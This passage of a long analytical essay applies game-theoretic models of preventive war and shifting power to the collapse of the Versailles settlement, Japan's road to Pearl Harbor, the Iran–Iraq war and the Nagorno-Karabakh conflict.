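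If the rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war preserves the settlement, though in other cases it destroys settlements. Suppose A could raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6 with a year-long weapons programme. B would notice and attack before the weapons were ready. A would have paid for the programme and got no more than it could have got by fighting without it, so A does not start the programme.

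If A can hide the programme, B no longer has a safe choice. A would gain a great deal by arming if it expected B to do nothing. If B assumed that A was arming and always attacked, A would have no reason to pay for the weapons, and B would be fighting to stop a programme that did not exist. A therefore neither always arms nor never arms, and B has to act on suspicion.

The more war destroys, the surer B should be that A is arming before it attacks. If war destroys 0.2 of the revenue, a needless war costs B 20, while being taken by surprise costs it only about 4 more than fighting would have. B should then attack only if it is at least 84% sure that A is arming. If war destroys only 0.05, a needless war costs B 5 and being taken by surprise costs it 23 more than fighting would have, so B should attack if it thinks there is at least an 18% chance that A is arming. In this second case, if A arms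 just often enough to keep B undecided about attacking, about four in five of B's attacks will hit a state that was not arming. This example is much simpler than Debs and Monteiro's model, but it agrees with their result that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

Debs and Monteiro use the argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States could not be certain that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Its leaders expected an easy victory and thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be far harder to deal with. In March 2003, after three months of inspections, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began two weeks later. American investigators concluded the following year that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

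The case fits the theory well, but the American government's public arguments are weak evidence of why it fought. A government that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein for other reasons would also have had a strong motive to talk about uncertain weapons. The timing is also a problem for the theory, because inspections should have reduced the doubt and made an attack less likely, unless American leaders thought that no inspection could reduce it enough. The case does show that a state can give up its weapons and still not get the safety it would gain under Chadefaux's bargain, if it cannot prove that they are gone.

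### How a preventive war can end

In the basic model, a preventive war ends when one side eliminates the other, but most real wars end differently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, and 67 of them ended short of total military victory.

In their model of successive battles, the danger comes from surprise attack, not from growth. Each battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse. If one side stops fighting while the other attacks, only the side that stopped can collapse, so any truce gives each side an incentive to attack.

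In their main example, two equal states each have 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle costs each side one unit and has an 18% chance of knocking one of them out, in which case the winner takes whatever is left. At the start there are 72 units to divide, but the two sides would together need 74.5 to give up the chance of a surprise attack. No division can satisfy both, so they fight.

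Each battle shrinks the total, so a surprise attack has less to win. After twelve battles 48 units remain, and the two sides together need just under 48 to refrain from attacking, so they stop fighting and divide what is left. Each gets 24, although both knew before the first battle that either side would have had 30 if it had given the other the whole prize then.

Peace could come after only five battles if each side could credibly threaten to answer a surprise attack by fighting to exhaustion. Neither can, because both know they will settle after the twelfth battle at the latest.

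This proves that a war caused by a commitment problem can end in a bargain, but such an ending is uncommon in the example. The chance that both sides survive twelve battles is only about 9%, so one side usually collapses first. Applying the result to a state rising through economic growth takes an extra step. Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect their results to carry over because all large, rapid shifts create the same basic problem. Fighting makes a surprise attack less profitable by destroying the stakes, but it would stop a rise only if it destroyed the sources of the growth. If it did not, and the peace terms did not hold the rising state back, the declining state would face the same choice again a few years after the peace.

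### The shifts that endanger a settlement

Together, these results make speed less decisive than in the basic model. A declining state has reason to attack if the whole expected rise is large compared with the cost of war, even when each year's change is small. A slow shift gives the rising state time to pay compensation and gives both sides time to negotiate limits and watch each other. If they cannot use the time in any of these ways, a slow shift may be nearly as dangerous as a fast one.

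Economic growth and secret weapons endanger a peace settlement in different ways. Growth is gradual and easy to see, so it rarely surprises anyone, but a state can hardly give it up without becoming poor. A weapons programme is much easier to give up but also much easier to hide, and a single success may suddenly change the odds of winning a war. A treaty that limits armies but not industry therefore addresses only part of the problem, and even those limits depend on whether the other side can detect a violation and would be willing to fight over it.

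## Did German recovery bring down the settlement of 1919?

The Treaty of Versailles, signed on 28 June 1919, had two weaknesses. It limited Germany's army but left the country most of its industry, and the limits held only while the other powers were willing to enforce them. Germany began to break them openly in 1935, and on 1 September 1939 it invaded Poland.

### What the treaty fixed and what it left alone

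Germany had to cut its army to 100,000 men by the end of March 1920. The treaty abolished conscription and the general staff, and it banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines, poison gas and most heavy artillery. Germany could keep no troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres east of it. Allied troops would occupy the land west of the river and leave in stages after five, ten and fifteen years if Germany kept to the terms. In 1921 the Allies set German reparations at 132 billion gold marks, although few of their experts expected to collect more than about 50 billion.

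Germany lost all its colonies, about an eighth of its territory in Europe and a tenth of its people. It still had about 62 million inhabitants to France's 39 million. In 1920, a poor year for both countries, Germany made about 7.6 million tons of steel and France about 2.7 million. The armies in the west had fought mostly on French and Belgian soil, so German factories were intact. Germany's position in the east had improved in one respect. In 1914 it had faced a Russian empire allied to France, but by 1920 its eastern neighbours were Poland, Czechoslovakia and other new states much weaker than itself.

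German recovery was therefore easy to foresee. The French government had wanted to separate the Rhineland from Germany permanently, but gave up this demand in return for the temporary occupation and for treaties in which the United States and Britain promised to help France if Germany attacked it without provocation. The American Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919 and again in March 1920, and never voted on the promise to France. The British promise depended on the American one, so it also lapsed.

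The 1938 output figures in Harrison's (1998) *The economics of World War II* show how much the British and American guarantees to France mattered. At 1990 prices, Germany's GDP was $351 billion and France's was $186 billion. With Britain's $284 billion, the two western powers together produced about a third more than Germany, and with America's $800 billion the three would have produced more than three and a half times as much as Germany. If the guarantees had held, even a fully recovered Germany would have had a poor chance in a war against France. Without them, recovery would eventually make Germany stronger than France, and French leaders had to plan for that from 1920 on.

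### Enforcement gives way to revision

The German government resigned rather than sign the treaty. According to 1914-1918-online's *Versailles, Treaty of*, the National Assembly approved the signing unconditionally only shortly before an Allied ultimatum ran out. Later German governments carried out the terms reluctantly and looked for ways to loosen them.

France came closest to a preventive war in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry, after Germany fell behind on deliveries of timber and coal. The German government paid workers there to refuse to cooperate. It printed the money to do so, which helped turn severe inflation into hyperinflation, and it ended this policy in September. France had seized the main source of German strength against almost no armed resistance. But holding the Ruhr was expensive, Britain disapproved,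 and in early 1924 the franc fell so sharply that France needed loans from American and British banks. France could not afford to stay, and once it left, German industry could grow again.

The Dawes Plan of 1924 set reparations at 1 billion marks in the first year, rising to 2.5 billion in the fifth, gave Germany a large foreign loan and made it much harder for France to impose sanctions alone. French troops left the Ruhr in 1925. Over the next few years foreign investors, mostly American, lent Germany more than it paid in reparations. The plan kept reparations going by speeding up the recovery that France feared.

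At Locarno in October 1925, Germany accepted its borders with France and Belgium and the demilitarised Rhineland, and Britain and Italy guaranteed them. Germany made no such promise about its borders with Poland and Czechoslovakia, agreeing only to submit disputes with them to arbitration. It joined the League of Nations the next year. Allied arms inspectors left Germany in January 1927, although they had found many violations. By then the German army was secretly training pilots in the Soviet Union, and it soon did the same with tank crews.

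The Young Plan of 1929 reduced the payments again and spread them over 59 years. In return for German agreement, the Allies promised to leave the Rhineland five years early, and the last French troops left on 30 June 1930. At Lausanne in July 1932 the creditors replaced the remaining debt with a single payment of 3 billion marks, which Germany never made. Germany had paid about 20 billion of the original 132 billion marks.

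The settlement also included a procedure for revising it. Article 19 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the first part of the treaty, allowed the League's Assembly to advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable or that endangered peace. The Assembly could only advise, and it generally had to be unanimous, so a state that stood to lose could block the advice. Bolivia tried to use the article against Chile in 1920, and China raised it against its unequal treaties with foreign powers in 1929. The Assembly recommended no revision in either case. All the changes that Germany won came from conferences of the great powers.

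A stronger Article 19 would probably not have solved France's problem. French leaders already had ways to make concessions, but they lacked a reason to believe that Germany would stop asking for more once it was strong.

### Was revision too slow, or did it fail to buy peace?

By the time Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, international agreements had already freed Germany from reparations, occupation and inspection. In December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States had also accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, within a system that gave security to all. Anyone who blames the collapse of the settlement on slow revision has to explain why these concessions did so little to prevent it.

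The concessions did not win the German republic much support at home. Ten weeks after the last occupying troops left, the Nazi party went from 12 seats in parliament to 107. Three weeks after Lausanne, it won 37 percent of the vote. The Depression affected these elections far more than foreign policy did, so the results are not evidence that concessions encouraged extremism. But ending the most hated terms was not enough to satisfy voters during an economic collapse.

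The concessions did not reduce German demands either. Nine months after the evacuation, Heinrich Brüning's government announced a customs union with Austria, and France used its financial power to stop it. Brüning was a conservative Catholic, and Hitler did not take office until almost two years later. The commitment account predicts that a rising state will keep making demands after it receives concessions.

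Two points support the view that revision was too slow. No conference changed the Polish border, which Germans objected to more than almost anything else in the treaty. The concessions Germany did win came late. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister who negotiated most of them, died in October 1929, before the Young Plan took effect or the troops left the Rhineland. Faster revision might have helped him and politicians like him, but nobody can say whether it would have enabled the republic to survive the Depression.

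The order of the concessions probably did more harm than their pace. While French troops stood on the Rhine, Germany could not defend the Ruhr, and any government in Berlin that rearmed openly risked losing it. After the troops left in June 1930, France could return only by invading. The evacuation removed both a German grievance and a means of enforcing the treaty, three years before a government that intended to fight came to power in Germany. Ending reparations first and keeping the occupation until 1935, as the treaty allowed, would have relieved German taxpayers without changing the military balance.

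### Rearmament from 1933 to 1939

Hitler withdrew Germany from the League and the international disarmament conference in October 1933. He announced conscription in March 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland a year later. At first he hid the scale of rearmament. History Revealed's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* describes how the government paid arms makers with bills issued through a front company. These "MeFo bills", which the central bank backed, covered about half the cost of rearmament until 1936–37.

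The table compares German and British military spending as a share of national income. The German figures for 1934 and 1938 come from a student journal, *Populo Spring 2019* (2019). The British figures for those years come from Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* and cover financial years beginning in April. The other figures come from Harrison.

| Year | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
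| 1934 | 6% | 2.8% |
| 1938 | 17% | 7.7% |
| 1939 | 23% | 15% |
| 1940 | 40% | 44% |

Estimates for Germany vary because so much of the spending was secret. The journal gives 8 percent for 1935, whereas The Strategist's *It's been done before* gives more than 10 percent from 1935 on, citing the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre. By all the estimates, Germany spent at least twice as large a share of its income as Britain until 1939.

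The economic balance between Germany and France shifted less than the military balance. Germany, excluding Austria, had about 1.6 times as many people as France in 1920 and about 1.7 times as many in 1938. Its already large lead in steel grew as French industry stagnated in the 1930s, and French output in 1938 was still below its 1929 level. But the military balance reversed. France had the strongest army in Europe in the 1920s, when Germany was allowed 100,000 men. In 1939 Germany had 4.5 million men under arms by Harrison's count. France had 5 million after mobilising, and Britain had 480,000.

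Recovery made the shift in power possible, but a government had to decide to use industry to make weapons. This fits well with Debs and Monteiro's observation that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investment. Germany had the same factories and population in the 1920s but spent little on arms, and its neighbours had much less to fear.

### Why France and Britain did not attack first

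France and Britain had several years to attack Germany before it grew strong, but did not. This is the most obvious problem for an explanation of the outbreak of war in 1939 that relies on the fears of declining states.

The destructiveness of war is part of the answer. HistoryNet estimates that the First World War killed more than 700,000 people from Britain and 1.4 million from France, and argues that these losses made starting another war virtually impossible for either democracy. Under the model's threshold of d/(1 − d), French leaders who expected another war to destroy two-fifths of what they were fighting for would have attacked only if the shift in power exceeded two-thirds. No one can measure how much destruction they expected, but if they expected a great deal, that would explain why a large shift did not lead them to attack.

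The remilitarisation of the Rhineland in March 1936 was the clearest opportunity to enforce the settlement. Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the zone, and only three battalions crossed the Rhine. He knew that a French response would force them, in his words, "to withdraw again with our tails between our legs" (Weisiger, *Logics of War*, 2013). But the French general staff greatly overestimated the German force and said it could not act without a general mobilisation. The British government, which had guaranteed the zone at Locarno, did not want to fight over German troops on German soil.

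According to HistoryNet, neither country had a force able to deal Germany a decisive blow at any time from 1936 to 1939. This is compatible with Hitler's fear, since France could probably have driven out a few battalions. But France would then have had to stop Germany from rearming, the same problem it had met in the Ruhr. A success that lasted a year or two would have been worth much less than the lasting victory assumed in the model.

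British and French leaders also did not know how much Hitler wanted. Until the end of 1938, everything he did was consistent with the aims of a nationalist who wanted equal rights for Germany and a state that included all German speakers. Powell quotes Alexander Cadogan, the senior official in the British Foreign Office, who was "quite prepared to believe" that taking Austria might be only the first stage of an expansion eastwards, but was not certain of it. If Hitler's aims were limited, a preventive war would have caused a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

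Other historians think British leaders understood the danger well and were waiting for a better time to face it. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that the government did not expect appeasement to prevent a war with Germany. The government believed that the balance of power had already moved in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis. It expected British rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade, so it thought it sensible to delay the confrontation.

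This would explain why Britain made concessions in 1938 and fought in 1939. It also means that Britain was no longer the declining state, at least in its own forecasts, and so had no motive for preventive war. According to Engelsberg Ideas, British strategists called their financial reserves and industry the "fourth arm of defence" and thought that if Britain and France could avoid losing a short war, they would probably win a long one.

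The spending figures are harder to reconcile with a deliberate plan to buy time. British defence spending stayed below 3 percent of GDP until 1937, according to The Strategist, and the Treasury regularly refused requests for more so that it could balance the budget. The government had understood the threat since 1933 but made little use of the first four years. Once rearmament began in earnest, though, it was very large. Spending rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, the largest peacetime increase in British history.

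Some scholars read Chamberlain's policy as an attempt to deter Germany. Bombers would threaten German cities, and fighters would prevent a quick defeat, so Hitler would face a long war that he could not win. *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009) contains a reply to Ripsman and Levy and their response. It is hard to tell from the record which of the two readings is right, because a government that hoped to deter Germany would have built many of the same aircraft as one that expected to fight it later. In a 2025 essay on the lessons of the 1930s, the economic historian Adam Tooze judges that British strategy helped to win the war, in combination with American and Soviet power, but failed as deterrence between 1936 and 1939.

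Whatever Britain's motive for the concession at Munich in September 1938, both Britain and Germany used the following year to rearm. Most British fighter squadrons still flew biplanes at the time of Munich, but by the summer of 1940 Britain had Hurricanes, Spitfires and a working chain of radar stations. Germany also seized what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, including several hundred good tanks, some of which it used against France. Powell gives Czechoslovakia as an example of a prize that is itself a source of military power, so the concession at Munich improved Germany's chances in a war as well as giving it territory.

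### Why Germany fought in 1939

If Britain was growing stronger, Germany had a reason to fight soon. In November 1937 Hitler told his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that its position could only get worse. Weisiger reports that both sides saw the German lead shrinking as British rearmament sped up. Joachim von Ribbentrop, who became foreign minister in 1938, predicted that the British would use diplomacy to play for time. As soon as Poland fell, Hitler wanted to attack France that autumn, arguing that time probably favored the western powers.

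He was right about the trend. By a rough calculation from the shares in the table and Harrison's GDP estimates, Germany spent about 2.7 times as much on its forces as Britain in 1938, about twice as much in 1939, and only a tenth more in 1940. Germany built 2,300 combat aircraft and Britain 1,300 in the last four months of 1939, but in 1940 Germany built 6,600 and Britain 8,600. The war itself caused part of Britain's gain, since Britain would not have spent 44 percent of its income on arms in peacetime, but the trend was already clear in 1939.

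The long-run balance also favoured Germany's enemies. Britain, France and their empires had a combined GDP of more than $1,000 billion in 1938, against about $750 billion for Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies. Harrison argues that generalship, surprise and troop quality mattered most in the first part of the war, when Germany and Japan won their great victories, and that economic size decided the outcome after 1942. To win, Germany had to do so quickly, before its opponents were ready.

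The Soviet Union worried Hitler more. Its armed forces more than quadrupled between 1933 and 1939, to over 4 million men. In a 1936 memorandum, Hitler asked his readers to imagine the Red Army after another ten, fifteen or twenty years of growth. Stalin's purge of his officers in 1937 and 1938 then crippled that army for a time and made him eager to avoid a war. In August 1939 he signed a pact that let Germany attack Poland without fighting the Soviet Union.

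Weisiger treats the German war as a preventive war, a reading he calls unconventional. He argues that Hitler believed Germany was in long-term decline because its growing population had too little land, while the Slavic nations, above all Russia, had room to grow. Hitler claimed in his writings of the 1920s that Germany was adding 900,000 people a year and would face starvation or subjection unless it conquered land in the east. He regretted that Germany had not attacked Russia in 1904, when Russia was losing a war to Japan.

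The theory behind this belief was wrong. Countries can buy food by exporting manufactured goods, and West Germany later became rich on about half the land that Germany held in 1937. The belief still affected what Hitler did. Weisiger thinks it explains why he took risks for gains that a patient government could have negotiated, such as remilitarising the Rhineland. It also helps explain why he refused to bargain with Stalin after defeat at Stalingrad, when a leader who had merely been too optimistic would have reduced his demands.

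This case supports the theory less than it seems to, because the models assume a shift that both sides can see. Russia could not have eased Hitler's deepest fear, which came from a racial doctrine, and he planned to fight in the east before the Soviet arms programme began. The visible shift in military strength better explains when the war came than why he wanted one.

The evidence is mixed even on the war's timing. Hitler had spoken of 1943–45, and in May 1939 he told his commanders that the arms programme for a showdown with Britain would be complete by 1943 or 1944. Tooze describes German rearmament as unbalanced and lacking in strategic direction, and says it brought the army's leaders close to mutiny. That makes it hard to see rearmament as part of a careful plan to strike at the moment of greatest advantage. Hitler seems to have seen Poland as an opportunity to begin early, partly because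 he expected Britain to back down again.

### Powell's reading of the British decision

Britain had accepted Germany's annexation of Austria and the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border regions of Czechoslovakia. It changed course after German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. Hitler had for the first time taken land whose people were mostly not German, so British leaders had new evidence that he wanted more than to unite German speakers. Within three weeks Chamberlain promised to defend Poland.

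Powell uses Britain as his example of a state that fights because it has learned enough about its opponent. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Hitler would not accept even the most that Britain was willing to concede in the long run.

The commitment problem explains how that could be so. A Germany that controlled Poland and the land beyond it would have had far more food, oil and labour, and Britain could not have relied on any promise Hitler made about how he would use them. In September 1938 he had said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and he broke his word within six months.

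Hitler may also have misjudged Britain. On 25 August 1939 he ordered the attack on Poland for the next day. Within four hours he learned that Britain had formally sealed its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight, and he cancelled the attack. He told Hermann Göring that he wanted to "see whether we can eliminate British intervention". On 31 August, the day before the invasion, he still expected Britain and France not to strike.

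Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have pressed Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known that Britain would stand firm, but thinks better information would have changed only the date of the war. His main evidence is that in the summer of 1940 Hitler knew Britain would not give him a free hand in the east and attacked Britain anyway. This evidence is weaker than Powell suggests, because Britain had already declared war and France had fallen, so attacking Britain was much less risky than it would have been in 1939. If Hitler had been sure in 1938 that he would face Britain, France and a rearmed Soviet Union together, he might have waited, and might never have had a good opportunity to attack.

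### Other explanations of the collapse

The simplest rival explanation is that Hitler wanted a war of conquest and would have started one whatever the balance of power. The Munich crisis supports this explanation. The agreement gave him the Sudetenland, and with it Czechoslovakia's border fortifications, without a battle, yet Weisiger shows that he nearly abandoned it because he did not want to postpone the war. In the model, a rising state would not want to fight for what it had just been given.

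But others shared Hitler's aims. Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's general staff until 1938 and later a leader of the plot to kill Hitler, had agreed with a report that Germany needed more living space and could get it only through war. Weisiger concludes that the generals mostly shared Hitler's goals and doubted only whether the army could achieve them. A different nationalist government would probably also have rearmed and pressed Poland, but it is much less certain that it would have gone on to occupy Prague and invade the Soviet Union.

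The Depression explains things that a theory of relative power leaves out. Unemployment in Germany reached about 6 million in early 1932, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932. Without the slump, Hitler would probably have stayed on the fringe of politics. The slump also affected the balance of power by cutting French output for most of the 1930s and giving the British Treasury reasons to refuse money for arms. The negotiators in 1919 could foresee that Germany would recover, but not the slump or what kind of government would control Germany's strength.

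American withdrawal fits the power-shift account more easily. *Military Competition Between Friends?* points out that the United States led the world economy between the wars but did not lead in politics. It had the largest economy in the world, yet spent 1 percent of its income on arms in 1939. If its promise to France had held, Germany would have had to plan from the start for a war against all three western powers, and neither recovery nor rearmament would have improved Germany's odds by much.

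Many Germans blamed the treaty itself, which they thought unjust, and on arms they had a fair argument. The preamble to the military clauses, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Peace Treaty of Versailles*, presents German disarmament as the start of "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations", but the other powers never agreed on one. The sense of injustice helps to explain why every German government wanted to change the treaty and why many people in Britain felt that Germany had a case.

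German resentment of the treaty does not explain when Germany broke it. Germans resented it at least as much in 1923 as in 1938, but in 1923 they could respond to the French occupation of the Ruhr only by stopping work. They began to break the terms openly when they had the means, or soon expected to have them. Resentment also does not explain why Hitler kept going after he had undone most of what Germans thought unjust. His occupation of Prague had nothing to do with the treaty's treatment of Germany, since the Czech lands had never belonged to the German state of 1871.

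Relative power explains why Germany complied when it was weak, why its demands grew after each concession, why it regained so much before 1939 without fighting, and why waiting looked dangerous to its leaders once Britain and the Soviet Union were rearming. It does not explain Hitler's rise or the size of his aims. Hitler also partly caused the shift in power that made war seem urgent in 1939. Britain tripled its defence spending in response to German rearmament, so a German government content to recover the borders of 1914 through pressure and patience might never have faced that shift.

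## Have other settlements failed or held for the same reason?

Japan also helped cause the power shift that became one of its reasons for war. At the end of 1936 it left a naval treaty that had kept the American fleet far smaller than American shipyards could have built. Five years later it attacked the United States, partly because its admirals expected the American fleet to outgrow theirs within two years.

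### The Washington Naval Treaty and Pearl Harbor

In the treaty of 6 February 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text in the British treaty series, FCDO (1924), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan could therefore have 60 percent of the American tonnage.

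Many Japanese officers wanted 70 percent of American naval strength. Naval planners expected an American fleet to lose about 30 percent of its fighting strength while crossing the Pacific, so a fleet of 10 would be worth 7 when it arrived, slightly stronger than a Japanese fleet of 6 but only equal to a fleet of 7. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 percent because the Americans would have to reduce their own fleet in return. He also obtained a ban on new fortifications on American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific, which Nakatani describes in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online as compensation for the ratio.

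The treaty restrained the United States more than Japan, since the United States could have built far more ships. The parties revised it once by agreement, at London in 1930, when they promised to lay down no replacement capital ships before 1937 and Japan obtained about 70 percent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers. Japanese opponents of the limits still wanted more, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty two years later. According to *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a press report in Papers Past, the Japanese ambassador said his country would scrap half its navy if all three main powers accepted a "common maximum limit". Equal fleets would have made Japan dominant in its own waters, and the others refused.

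Japan walked out of further talks on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders raised no alarm because they were sure they could win an arms race. They were right, but the United States did not try hard to win one until Germany defeated France in June 1940. The next month Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which called for 70 percent more naval tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers and 115 destroyers.

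*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports the Japanese navy's projections, which are shown in the table. The last column shows what they imply, assuming an American fleet would still have lost three-tenths of its strength on the way.

| Year | Japanese tonnage as a share of American | American strength on arrival, if Japan's is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 1.0 |
| 1942 | 65% | 1.1 |
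| 1943 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1944 | 30% | 2.3 |

The navy's reasoning appears in ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a chapter of a postwar history prepared by an American army office. At the end of 1941 the United States was building or planning more than 1.9 million tons of warships, and Japan less than 320,000. The navy thought that Japan could build at most 300,000 tons a year, even if the whole country's resources went to ships.

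On 1 November 1941 Japan's navy minister, Shimada, told a conference of government and military leaders that the navy had a very good chance in the early fighting but little confidence in a war that lasted into a third year. He added that if Japan kept negotiating and the talks failed, it would have to fight at a great disadvantage. Four days later the army chief of staff, Sugiyama, said that every day of delay made Japan's position worse.

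Japanese leaders did not trust a compromise either. Weisiger quotes a document, prepared for a conference on 6 September, warning that if Japan gave way for the sake of a temporary peace, a stronger United States "is sure to demand more and more concessions on our part". This is almost exactly the commitment problem Fearon describes, and here the declining state did attack first.

The model's numbers fit less well. A declining state's chance of winning cannot fall by more than its present level. In Powell's version, very patient leaders therefore gain from a preventive war only if their present chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that threshold is one in four. Japanese leaders did not talk as if their odds were that good. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano, admitted that Japan had "no sure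 way of bringing the enemy to his knees". But in 1941 the rising state set the terms, as in Fearon's version, where even a small expected decline can be enough to cause war.

Those terms are also the main rival explanation. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States cut off the oil exports that met 80 percent of Japan's needs. It would restore them only if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China. Japan had at most two years' supply at normal rates of use, and the head of its planning board warned that the stocks would run out by the middle of 1942. Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic ruin led Japan to war. The timing supports him, because the American building programme had been law for more than a year before Japan decided to fight. But the embargo pushed Japan toward war partly by speeding up the power shift, since its fleet could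 not fight without fuel.

American officials misjudged Japan as well. Dean Acheson, who helped run the embargo, thought no rational Japanese leader could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The attack did lead to disaster for Japan, but its leaders chose it anyway. If the Americans had believed Japan would fight, they might have asked for less.

None of this explains why Japan gave up a treaty that protected it. Its finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, thought Japan could not afford a confrontation with China, Britain and the United States, and he resisted the armed services' demands for more money. Rebellious soldiers murdered him on 26 February 1936. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* treats his death as the end of the policy that had produced the treaty. On relative power alone, Japan should have kept the treaty, so its withdrawal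 is better evidence for the influence of domestic politics than for the theory.

### The Algiers Agreement and the Iran–Iraq War

On 6 March 1975, at a summit of oil-exporting countries in Algiers, the shah of Iran and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, settled a dispute over the Shatt al-Arab, the river at the southern end of the Iran–Iraq border. A 1937 treaty had put most of the river border along the Iranian bank, which gave Iraq almost the whole river. The new agreement moved the border to the middle of the deepest channel. In return, Iran stopped supporting a Kurdish rebellion in northern Iraq, which collapsed within weeks.

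Iran was much stronger than Iraq. It had about three times as many people, and the United States was selling the shah some of its most advanced aircraft. Saddam gave up half of the river because he could not defeat the Kurds while Iran was arming them.

The Iranian revolution of 1979 reversed the balance, at least for a time. According to Weisiger, the new government gave up much of the army's advanced equipment and saw widespread desertions, then purged the officers after attempted coups. It had also lost its American ally by holding American hostages, and had criticised the Soviet Union over Afghanistan. Saddam had put down Kurdish and Shi'a opposition at home. On 17 September 1980 he declared the Algiers Agreement void, and five days later Iraqi troops invaded.

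Iraq was stronger relative to Iran in 1980 than in 1975, and it wanted terms to match. But it had reason to think that its advantage would not last, because Iran was still larger and richer and its army would recover. From that point of view, Iraq was a declining state with little time to act. Weisiger finds that scholars almost unanimously call the war preventive.

Suppose that Iran's chance of winning was 0.4 in 1980 and would return to 0.7 the next year. With d = 0.2 and patient leaders, the 0.3 rise exceeds the threshold of 0.25, so Iraq attacks. Iran could have offered to move the border back, but it might have demanded the river again as soon as its army recovered. Saddam knew that such a promise was unreliable because he was breaking his own.

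Saddam's war aims also suggest that he worried about the future. Iraq had only thirty miles of coast, which left its oil exports vulnerable. Besides the river, he demanded several islands in the Persian Gulf and autonomy for minorities in Iran, including the Arabs of Khuzistan, the province with most of Iran's oil. Several writers think he meant to detach Khuzistan and weaken Iran permanently, which would not have been necessary to settle a dispute over a river border.

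Fear of the revolution may have mattered as much as fear of Iran's army. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's new leader, promised to export the revolution, and Iraq had a large Shi'a population that might welcome it. An attacker, perhaps backed by Iran, tried to assassinate Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. Iran could have threatened Saddam's rule in this way even with a weak army, and a model of battlefield odds omits that danger.

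Saddam also overestimated how easily he would win. This can be compatible with the preventive explanation, because an attacker who expects less damage from war will attack over a smaller shift in power. If he expected war to destroy only 0.05 of what was at stake, a shift of little more than 0.05 would have been enough. But the Iranians stopped his advance within months and had carried the war into Iraq by 1982. Fighting continued until 1988, killed hundreds of thousands of people, and ended with a return to the pre-war position. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Saddam accepted the 1975 terms again so that he could move troops away from the Iranian border.

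### Nagorno-Karabakh since 1994

Azerbaijan attacked after its relative power had risen for 26 years, and it had no obvious reason to fear that waiting would weaken it. Armenia and Azerbaijan had been fighting since the late 1980s over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region of Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. The ceasefire of 12 May 1994 left Armenian forces in control of most of the region and of all or part of seven districts around it, about 14 percent of Azerbaijan's territory. The two sides signed no peace treaty, and no foreign troops stood between them. Russia had promised to defend Armenia, but not Karabakh.

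In the mid-1990s Azerbaijan's economy was less than twice the size of Armenia's. In 2006 a pipeline began carrying Azerbaijan's oil to the Mediterranean, and by 2014 its economy was more than six times the size of Armenia's. Between 2009 and 2018 Azerbaijan spent about $24 billion on its armed forces, while Armenia spent about $4 billion.

In 1997, Armenian President Levon Ter-Petrosyan argued publicly that time was not on Armenia's side and that Armenia should return most of the occupied districts while it could still get something for them. His ministers opposed him, and he resigned in February 1998. Talks continued for two more decades under the Minsk Group, a set of mediators led by France, Russia and the United States, but did not move the front line.

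Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. In 44 days, with drones from Turkey and Israel, it won back much of the lost territory, and the ceasefire gave it the rest of the seven districts. The war killed thousands of people, according to Meduza's *With U.S. mediation, Azerbaijan and Armenia sign peace deal* (2025). Russia sent about 2,000 peacekeepers to what remained of Armenian-held Karabakh. On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked again and took the region within a day, and the peacekeepers did not stop it. Nearly all of the Armenian population, more than 100,000 people, fled to Armenia.

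The lag account explains the war better than the preventive model does. The 1994 terms stayed the same while power shifted toward Azerbaijan, which had the grievance and fought once it could win. Armenia, the declining state, never tried to stop the shift by force. A preventive war would have made sense only if it could have ended Azerbaijan's growth, and with about 3 million people Armenia could hardly have occupied Baku and its oil fields. France had faced a similar but easier problem in the Ruhr.

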